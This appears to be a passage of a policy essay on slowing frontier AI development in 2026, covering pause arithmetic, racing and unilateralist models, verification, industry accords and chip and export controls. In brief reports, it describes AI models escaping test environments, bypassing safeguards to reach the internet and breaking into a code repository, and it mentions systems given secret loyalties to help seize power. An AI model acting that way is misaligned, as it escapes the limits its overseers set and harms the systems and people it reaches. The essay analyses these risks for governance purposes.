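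Some evidence suggests that developers use extra time for safety work when a model is near a dangerous threshold. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI had delayed Astra after tests showed critical hacking abilities. By September the company had run more tests and done additional safety work, meant to stop people from abusing the model and the model from taking unauthorised actions on its own. The delay lasted only weeks, and OpenAI chose its length.

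The development of GPT-6 Cyber is a better example of learning from an actual system. Over the summer, OpenAI's 5.6 models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into part of a large online code repository. The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI then built a simulation of the incident and used it in training GPT-6 Cyber. Nobody could have designed that exercise years earlier. But OpenAI learned from an accident that harmed another company, and a model that behaves well in a simulation of one incident may still misbehave in a different situation.

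It is also risky for a developer to pause just before its models reach a dangerous capability. The models are already worth stealing and can cause accidents, and their commercial value gives the developer a strong reason to move on. Toner does not extend her case for adaptation to AI systems that escape human control. She argues that societies have long experience of adjusting to criminals' use of new tools, but none of living with machines more capable than people.

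### Delays that end in a jump

A pause gains less time than it seems to if progress catches up afterwards. Suppose training efficiency triples every year and a developer normally trains a new model every four months, so each model has about 1.44 times the effective compute of the one before. If the developer skips a year of large training runs while its research continues as before, its next model will have three times the effective compute of the last one. The world will reach that level on the original date, and the pause will have delayed only the levels in between. Researchers will also have missed the two intermediate models they could have studied.

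How much catches up depends on what stops. By the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments take most of a leading developer's research computing, so a pause in final training runs alone would leave most of its research going, though methods seem to improve more slowly at small scale. If a pause in large runs slowed improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the delay that survives a one-year pause would be

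1 − ln 1.5 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.63 years

or about seven and a half months. These numbers are only illustrative, and a developer that kept buying chips during the pause could catch up faster. A delay lasts better if it also slows the experiments, but that costs the developer more.

### Whether people waste the time

Critics doubt that anyone uses the extra months well. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity points out that between early September and early November, Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings to its total and 15 fixes to its ledger. Entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. Garrity had warned that the longer a finding sits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. He also tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. He takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger.

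The low number of attacks is hard to interpret because Garrity's count doesn't distinguish flaws that owners patched before any attacker learned of them, which are defensive successes, from flaws that no attacker would ever have wanted. The duplicates are, if anything, a reason to hurry, because when several researchers with similar AI tools keep finding the same flaws, attackers with similar tools can find them too.

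Defenders responded mostly after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* lists five industry projects, announced between May and July, to speed up repairs to open-source software. IBM and Red Hat have backed one of them, Lightwell, with $5 billion. Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* reports that it has repaired over 400 flaws in widely used Java software since June. In July the US government also started a programme called Gold Eagle to receive and patch flaws on a large scale. Years of warnings about AI-assisted hacking had led to nothing similar. This sequence suggests that defenders need to know about a capability before they will act on it, so a developer that kept a dangerous model entirely secret would waste most of the time gained.

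The suspicion that companies use their lead to keep racing is harder to answer. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview and had a successor, Mythos 5, within months. About two months after OpenAI restricted Astra's hacking abilities, it offered selected customers GPT-6 Cyber, which it says is better than Astra at most hacking tasks. Newer models help defenders find flaws, but each one also starts a new period of preparation before maintainers have dealt with the results of the last. As long as the queue of unpatched flaws in open-source software grows by well over a hundred a week, paying more people to check reports and write fixes would probably improve security more than another month of delay.

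## Why more actors at the frontier make coordination harder

A developer acting alone can slow down only as much as its lead over rivals allows. To slow down more, it needs its rivals to slow down too, and that gets harder as their number grows. Competition gives each of them a reason to cut precautions, a larger group is more likely to include one that goes ahead regardless, and there are more commitments to verify.

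Who counts as an actor depends on the problem. Only the few developers that can advance the frontier can race each other, but anyone who holds a model's weights can publish them.

### How a race wears down precautions

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a contest between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. The rules are simple:

- Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *µ*.
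- It chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

*e* measures enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *µ* measures how much capability matters. A team gains one point by dropping every precaution, which often decides the race if *µ* is 1 but seldom does if *µ* is 20.

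Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own. Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Each extra win is worth *s* × *e* to it, because it gets *s* where it would have got *s*(1 − *e*) from a rival's victory. But it also runs an extra risk *ε* in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

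*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*)

If *µ*/(*en*) is greater than 1, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), which rises with every extra team.

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rivals'. A strong team can afford more caution, and the equilibrium is *s* = *x*/*K*, where *K* = *e*(*n* − 1) + 1. Teams with *x* above *K* take full precautions. The most capable team always wins, and averaging over its possible capabilities gives

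risk = 1 − *nµ*/((*n* + 1)*K*) if *µ* < *K*

risk = *K*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ) if *µ* ≥ *K*

Finally, suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the next team by *Δ*. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* − *Δ* is larger than that, which means only if *s* is above *Δ*/*e*. The leader therefore sets its safety at *Δ*/*e*, or at 1 if its lead is larger than *e*. The average risk is

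1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (*µ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ)

and the last term drops out if *µ* is smaller than *e*. The table applies these formulas with *e* = 0.5.

| What the teams know | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 60% | 80% |
| Their own capability, *µ* = 1 | 56% | 63% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability, *µ* = 1 | 42% | 53% | 67% | 82% |
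| Nothing, *µ* = 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability, *µ* = 5 | 3.0% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 17% |
| Everyone's capability, *µ* = 5 | 10% | 14% | 22% | 38% |

When precautions slow a team down a lot (*µ* = 1), each extra team makes a disaster more likely. When capability matters more and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five makes the race slightly safer. A team takes risks only if its capability is below a threshold, *K*, so the winner takes risks only if every team is below *K*, which is less likely with five teams than with two. But *K* also rises with the number of teams. With ten teams it is 5.5, above the highest possible capability, so every team cuts some precautions and a disaster becomes much more likely.

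Knowing rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the risk. In the table's last two rows, it raises the risk for two teams from 3% to 10%. A strong team that can't see its rivals takes full precautions, but it cuts them once it learns that a rival is just behind. With *µ* = 1, this knowledge lowers the risk, because all teams are weak enough to take risks when they can't see their rivals, and a team that learns it is comfortably ahead can take more precautions. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own.

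AI companies in 2026 are much closer to the case where every developer knows how capable its rivals are, because they publish benchmark scores and sell their models to each other's engineers. Hiding progress might make the race less intense, but Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

Under the rule *s* = *Δ*/*e*, a theft could raise the risk of disaster without adding a team, by shrinking the leader's lead (*Δ*). With *e* = 0.5, a lead of 0.4 supports a safety level (*s*) of 0.8, or a 20% risk of disaster. If a rival steals enough to cut the lead to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. This example illustrates Ladish and Heim's claim that better security would lower competitive pressure, but it applies only if the thief can compete to build the next model.

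These percentages are not forecasts. The model has one finish line, whereas real developers release a new system every few months and can change course between releases. It assumes that caution always slows development, although some customers pay for reliable products. It also assumes that all the danger comes from competition, so a team with no rivals has no reason to cut precautions, but a real monopolist could still be careless or mistaken.

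### One release is enough

A group of actors can also cause trouble when they are not competing. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive* magazine pieced the mechanism together and published it, because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to introduce a general problem. If any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, the member most optimistic about that step decides for all of them.

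In their model, each actor estimates the value of the step and acts if the estimate is positive. Estimates contain random errors. If the step is in fact harmful and each actor has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

which is also the formula for repeated attempts at a task. If each developer has a 10% chance of recklessly publishing a dangerous model, the chance of at least one publication is 27% with three developers and 65% with ten. Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which the harm is as large as a typical error (one standard deviation). Each actor then has a 16% chance of misjudging it, and four actors together have about an even chance of acting.

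Everyone in this model wants what is best for the world. Real companies also profit from releases, and real governments want an advantage over other governments, so *p* may be higher in practice.

They also differ between actors. Suppose nine developers each have a 1% chance of a reckless release and a tenth has a 50% chance. The total is

1 − 0.99⁹ × 0.5 ≈ 54%

and almost all of it comes from the tenth developer. Adding another careful company would make little difference, so it matters at least as much who reaches the frontier as how many do.

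The formula also assumes that the actors' errors are independent, and they seldom are. Developers read the same papers, hire from each other and run similar tests. A simple way to allow for this is to suppose that with probability *r* they all reach the same judgement, and that otherwise they judge independently. The chance of a reckless release becomes

*rp* + (1 − *r*)(1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ)

With *p* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.5, the probability is 19% for three developers and 38% for ten, compared with 27% and 65% without correlation. With perfect correlation, it stays at 10% regardless of the number of developers. Shared judgement therefore reduces the effect of adding developers, but it helps only if the judgement is sound. If every developer relies on a test that misses a dangerous ability, *p* rises for all of them at once.

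Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies, including pooling evidence and holding a vote whose result every actor accepts. If each of five actors independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one does so is 41%. The chance that a majority wrongly votes to act is under 1%, but a vote gives this protection only if the outvoted actors comply.

An actor can also correct for the unilateralist's curse without talking to anyone, by acting only if the estimated benefit is well above zero. In one worked example, the right threshold is 0.54 standard deviations for two actors and 1 for four. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a reply on the web forum LessWrong, stresses that the curse therefore doesn't affect actors who correct for it. That is correct, but the right threshold depends on how many others could act, and nobody who holds a leaked model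 knows how many copies there are.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to the whole idea of the curse, citing a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than their failures. Mistakenly publishing model weights also can't be undone, whereas a developer that wrongly holds a model back can publish it the next year, having lost a year's benefits.

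The same arithmetic makes agreements harder, because a plan that needs every developer fails if any one of them doesn't comply. If each developer has a 90% chance of joining a pause and keeping to it, the chance that all of them do is 73% with three developers and 35% with ten. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of Anthropic, describes the company's early pledge to slow down if every rival did the same. The blog had dismissed the pledge in June 2026 as one Anthropic would never have to keep, since at least one rival would always refuse.

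### Who can check whom

Even willing rivals need to know that the others are keeping their word. If each of *n* actors has to reach an arrangement with every other, the number of pairs is

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

If every pair of frontier actors needs its own inspection arrangement, three actors need 3 arrangements and ten need 45, and an eleventh would add ten more. With a common inspector, each actor needs only one arrangement, so the eleventh adds only one. But every actor has to trust that inspector with its secrets, which is easier for companies under one government than for rival states.

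Anthropic's delay in training its next model shows what outsiders can check. In November 2026 the company said it had moved the start of pretraining from November to January. The blog Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. It accepts that something was delayed, because Anthropic had already told investors of a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed for its share sale in October, and false statements there carry legal risk.

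Some promises are harder to verify than a delay because they depend on how a company describes its own work. Anthropic has said that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to solve this verification problem with embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. Evaluators who serve several companies would act as a common inspector, so each pair of companies would not have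 to check each other.

Laboratories would still need a common measure to coordinate limits on AI. OpenAI has proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and it wants to track progress with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so outsiders can't easily compare companies' figures, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

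Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and a large staff, all of which are hard to hide, so an agreement on frontier training could cover nearly everyone who matters. Coverage that broad isn't possible for the use of models already in circulation, because a group that runs a stolen or downloaded model on two dozen rented chips will not sign an agreement and may never be noticed. Inspectors cannot visit a group that nobody has identified.

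### Attempts at joint restraint in 2026

People inside the companies describe the problem much as the racing model does. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier* said that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. The signatories included Pachocki and John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines.

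Anthropic's revised safety policy of February 2026 reflects competitive pressure. It dropped an earlier pledge to stop development whenever the company's safeguards were inadequate, and it no longer commits the company to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the rule *s* = *Δ*/*e*, in which a leader is as careful as its lead permits. Such a policy gives the least protection when several companies are level, which is also when the race is most intense. A company in that position could cite Bostrom's point that stopping alone hands the lead to someone less careful.

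In September, industry leaders appeared to agree that AI progress should slow. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour period. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. He proposed three steps: embedded evaluators at every frontier company, coordination between companies in democratic countries on standards and limits, and coordination with other governments, including China's.

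The companies moved fastest on the part of the plan that required nothing of their rivals. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that neither his reply nor Elon Musk's three-word reply endorsed the full plan. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown as competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump.

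Competition law also makes coordination harder, because a court may treat rival companies that agree to hold back their products as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Amodei has said that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

On 29 September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and no Chinese developer signed it. Nvidia signed, but it earns its money by selling chips, and a faster race increases demand for them. UA.News reports that Nvidia's chief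 executive, Jensen Huang, doesn't share Amodei's and Altman's view that the industry needs to slow down.

Some companies have nevertheless slowed down on their own. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its most capable models in September, after one of them bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet, and that OpenAI said it lost ground to competitors as a result. Anthropic's six-week delay followed no such incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment. He calls six weeks very substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

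If Anthropic's lead is three months, the delay gives up as much as half of it. The actual loss is less than that, because smaller experiments have continued, according to UA.News, and Anthropic kept releasing models it had already trained. Still, a company in a close race chose to delay, which is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the racing model. It may also have had commercial reasons, such as keeping its weights from being stolen and maintaining a good reputation with customers and recruits. Tech Trenches notes that the company's shares rose on the day of the announcement, but also that index funds were buying them for unrelated reasons.

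Amodei now wants to turn such choices into law. He proposes that each company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one, and that the government be able to block training or releases. On the same day, OpenAI called for common standards so that careful companies don't lose out to faster ones. By 2 December, the leaders of Google DeepMind and Microsoft had also called for limits, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier* (2026). A law would solve the cartel problem and bind American companies that wouldn't volunteer.

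Amodei's plan would also let the leading companies help write the rules for everyone behind them. David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, calls the plan regulatory capture, meaning that a company uses regulation to protect itself from competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that an unrestrained race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning it and doubts that the industry should police itself.

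An American law would not bind China. After Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in September, the White House announced further talks and a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can help keep an accident from becoming a crisis, but it does not limit anyone's AI training. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China. This suspicion was predictable because Amodei had coupled his call for cooperation with support for export controls.

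China may be less of an obstacle than this suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese developers stay close behind American ones by learning from their models, methods and mistakes. Without this, by its estimate, they would trail by about twice as many months. If American companies held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have six months' less material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Restricting the American companies' own computing or methods would shrink their lead, but probably not eliminate it, according to ChinaTalk.

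If this is right, the racing model overstates the number of independent racers, because in it each team's capability is independent of the others'. A leader that slows down also slows its followers to some extent. This argument holds only while the followers remain behind. A Chinese company that had caught up, or a state that had stolen the newest weights and could build on them, could keep advancing without waiting for another developer.

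The events of 2026 fit the theory that more actors make agreement harder in one respect. Within hours, companies made promises that each could keep alone, but binding limits on everyone's pace, which require everyone's cooperation, were still not in place by early December. This doesn't directly test the theory, because there is no comparable case with fewer companies.

### The case for several developers

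Merging developers would reduce the number of actors, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. Some AI governance proposals would combine all Western work on AGI in a single project. In a LessWrong post, Tom and Rose conclude that nobody should be confident this would be good, and that it would probably be bad.

They accept that one project would reduce racing between Western companies, though teams inside it might still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies too. The effect on the race with China is less clear. Pooling all Western chips might lengthen the American lead and allow more time for caution. But China might respond by pooling its own, and a project founded to beat China would find it politically hard to stop at the crucial moment.

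Merging frontier projects into one would also have mixed effects on security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could call on government experts. But it would be the most valuable target in the world, so attackers might come earlier and with more resources. Tom and Rose think merging would do more to keep weights from ordinary criminals than from China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying.

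Their main objection is that a single project would concentrate power. Competing companies employ people with both the expertise and the motive to expose a rival's misconduct. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best models widely instead of keeping them for themselves. Without rivals, a small group could more easily give a powerful system secret loyalties and use it to seize control of the government, perhaps permanently. The founders could write checks and balances into the project's rules, but its leaders could later abandon them, whereas a company can't decide to have no competitors.

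This harm doesn't appear in the racing model, where a rival's success is never worse than a disaster and a single winner is no worse than any other. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) acknowledge a similar difficulty in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper on unilateral action. Norms that help a group act together also help groups that ought to fail. For example, society is better off if each boss in a mafia cartel is ready to walk out whenever he likes.

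Amodei adds that a careful company can improve the others by example, which he calls a race to the top. When somebody joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do this, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI quickly promised to match the embedded evaluators, which is at least one public case of imitation. But Amodei is describing his own company's strategy, and he concedes that it works best for a leading company and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a race to the top also drives the race to superintelligence.

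Tom and Rose say they might come to favour a single project if several could not be made secure, if regulation could not restrain Western racing, or if China turned out to have too few chips to respond. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many people who work on the problem put it. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% has much more reason to accept a dangerous concentration of power in exchange for a slower race.

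## Ways of slowing the spread and what they cost

Some measures against proliferation don't depend on agreement between rivals. A developer can keep its weights private or block competitors that train on its model's answers, and a government can restrict the sale of chips. Each closes one route and leaves others open. Most do nothing about copies that people already have, though chip controls are the main exception.

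### Withholding weights

A developer that keeps its weights private prevents most people from getting their own copy of a strong model. It also limits how much others can improve the model after release, since customers can train it only on the developer's terms. The weights can still be stolen, so withholding them works only as well as the developer's security, which outside estimates put well below the top of RAND's security scale.

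Much of the harm from withholding weights falls on users, who lose the privacy and control that open weights offer. Developers also lose the benefits of openness. Chinese companies gave up revenue by publishing weights, but ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) credits that openness with winning them trust, brand recognition and users around the world.

Several of these companies became more cautious in autumn 2026. The journalists Ding and Anderson reported in November that Alibaba had unveiled the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. Qwen is one of the most downloaded open-weight families in the world. Tencent removed some hacking functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it, much as Moonshot had with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In August, Zhipu had warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing GLM-5.3.

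Ding and Anderson connect the change to pressure from the Chinese government, which had just proposed new export rules. There were other reasons for caution. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, and Kimi K3 had earlier broken out of a test environment at AISI. Alibaba may also have had a commercial motive, since customers who can't download a model have to pay its developer to use it. Only Alibaba is withholding a model's weights from the public. Tencent and Moonshot still released theirs, and anyone who has them can try to train the missing skills back in.

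### China's draft export rules

On 16 October 2026, China's ministries of commerce and science proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of controlled exports. A company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights and source code, if the model crossed any one of three thresholds:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations
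- it has at least 2 trillion weights
- it ranks among the world's top ten in a public evaluation

None of these thresholds measures danger closely. According to ChinaTalk, no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the computing threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth of that much. Four had crossed the size threshold, but a developer can avoid it by making its model slightly smaller. Zhipu's GLM-5.4, released in November, has only 750 billion weights, and the company says it performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion. The top-ten threshold is very broad, because a model could qualify on usage or training efficiency alone, and the draft doesn't name the rankings that count.

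Other parts of the draft address misuse more directly. They would ban the export of AI that generates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, and require a licence for tools that find software flaws if they meet certain criteria, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

Under China's proposed export controls, the treatment of a large model would depend on how its developer supplies it abroad. The table combines details from Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026), ChinaTalk and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

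| How a Chinese company supplies a covered model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, app or programming interface | Outside the proposed restrictions |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the proposed restrictions |
| Newly published weights | Licence, possibly automatic |
| On the company's own servers abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| Weights licensed to a foreign company | Licence |

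If licences for open-weight models really are automatic, the rules would mainly give the government a record of each release and a way to block later ones. If officials often refused licences, China would close what is now the main source of strong open-weight models. The rules could soon cover nearly every Chinese flagship model, since Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion weights.

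The government does not appear to have adopted the rules by early December. The comment period ended on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), a law firm's note dated 3 December, still treats them as a proposal. One part has been in force since 16 October and requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, including deals already under way. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), from a Beijing law firm, gives licensing model weights for use abroad as an example of what they must register. It warns companies not to rely yet on the proposed exemptions.

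Announcing such a rule in advance can speed up the spread it is meant to control. ChinaTalk notes that the exemption for public technology gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rule is final. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in early November, while the government was still taking comments. It is not known whether the draft rule affected the timing of the release.

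The United States tried something similar in January 2025, when the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put export controls on the weights of some closed models (FedScoop, *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*). The reason given in a leaked draft was that models trained with 10²⁶ operations would make it much easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction (Transformer, *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know*). The Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, a month after China proposed controls with the same computing threshold.

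### Chip export controls

Chip controls limit what someone can do with a stolen or downloaded model, and slow developers trying to catch up by training their own. They restrict only the countries they target and matter most for work that needs thousands of chips.

American controls have covered China's purchases of the most advanced AI chips since 2022, but they dealt less clearly with renting access to them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, as data centres there rented computing to Chinese companies that couldn't buy the hardware. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that it said was meant to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026).

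The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives a company based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 has a score of 15,832, so the limit is about 758 H100s. The limit is about 330 for Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

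The next table compares that limit with the hardware estimates for Kimi K3.1 Pro given earlier.

| Hardware | Processing performance | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 24 H100s, to run one compressed copy | 380,000 | 3% |
| 528 H100s, to run 5,000 sessions | 8.4 million | 70% |
| 560 H100s, to train all its weights | 8.9 million | 74% |
| 20,000 H100s, roughly DeepSeek's reported stock | 317 million | 26 times |

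A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough computing to run or retrain a leading open-weight model without reaching the limit, but not the 50,000 GB300 chips that Liang said he needed for a new one. Data centres count together if they share computing resources or workloads, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That should restrict training models more than running them, because the chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, while separate copies of a model can run in separate places. Criminals who rent 24 chips are far below the limit, and most of them don't work for a Chinese company. The rule is aimed at actors who might reach the frontier and does very little about misuse of models that are already public.

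Early reports suggest the rule could slow those actors considerably. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Zhipu had hoped to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, by the end of 2026, but one of these people said the rule could delay it until at least the first quarter of 2027. The sources are anonymous, and the article appeared a week after the rule took effect, so these are forecasts of its effects.

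Longer intervals between releases also increase the average lag. Suppose Moonshot were the only open-weight developer and each new model were four months behind the frontier on release. The lag would grow by a month every month until the next release. The average would be 4 + 3 = 7 months with releases every six months, and 4 + 6 = 10 months with yearly releases. Other developers release models in between, so the actual increase would be smaller unless the rule delayed them as well.

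### Smuggling, legal doubts and Chinese chips

It is hard to tell how many restricted chips have reached China illegally. On 23 November, the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and Apex Enterprise Solutions to its Entity List, which means suppliers need a licence to sell them controlled technology. Megaspeed is a Singapore-based cloud company that American authorities had been investigating since 2024, and Apex is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* reports that Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing in Southeast Asia.

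The department said there was a "significant risk" that Apex was or could become involved in smuggling. Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling* notes that the specific findings behind the listing are unclear. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The public evidence that Chinese companies smuggled chips is much less clear than the evidence that they rented them on a huge scale, which many lawyers thought was legal.

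BIS had advised that providing computing as a service fell outside its rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently assuming it needed new powers from Congress to control such services. The House passed the bill in January 2026. If it never becomes law and a court finds that BIS lacked the authority, Chinese companies could go back to renting computing power. Transformer favours another bill, the Chip Security Act, which would address smuggling by requiring a way to verify where advanced chips are.

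The new rule also burdens other countries. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. According to The Business Times, Asian data centres have begun looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The hourly rent for an Nvidia B300 fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. If the rule contributed to that fall, it made running a model slightly cheaper for everybody else, including criminals.

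The controls also make it harder to negotiate with China about AI. China's foreign ministry called the new rule "economic coercion" and promised countermeasures (Global News, *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*). American officials have sometimes held back to avoid friction with Beijing, as in June, when the administration delayed putting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies on the Entity List (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*).

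Opponents of the controls also argue that they encourage China to make its own chips, since a Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia is a guaranteed customer for Huawei. Alibaba already hopes that its own chips will eventually make up for the loss of rented ones. Transformer, which supports the controls, accepts that they speed up domestic production. But it argues that catching up will still take years, as Liang expects, and that a few years could be decisive if AI is about to start improving itself. The strength of the opponents' objection therefore depends on when dangerous capabilities arrive. A control that loses its effect after five years may be worthwhile if the danger comes in two, but would be inadequate against a risk that lasts for decades.

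### Action against distillation

A developer can make its model harder to imitate by stopping outsiders from collecting the model's answers. This also limits how much people can improve an open-weight model after release by fine-tuning it on a stronger model's answers. It doesn't affect answers they have already collected.

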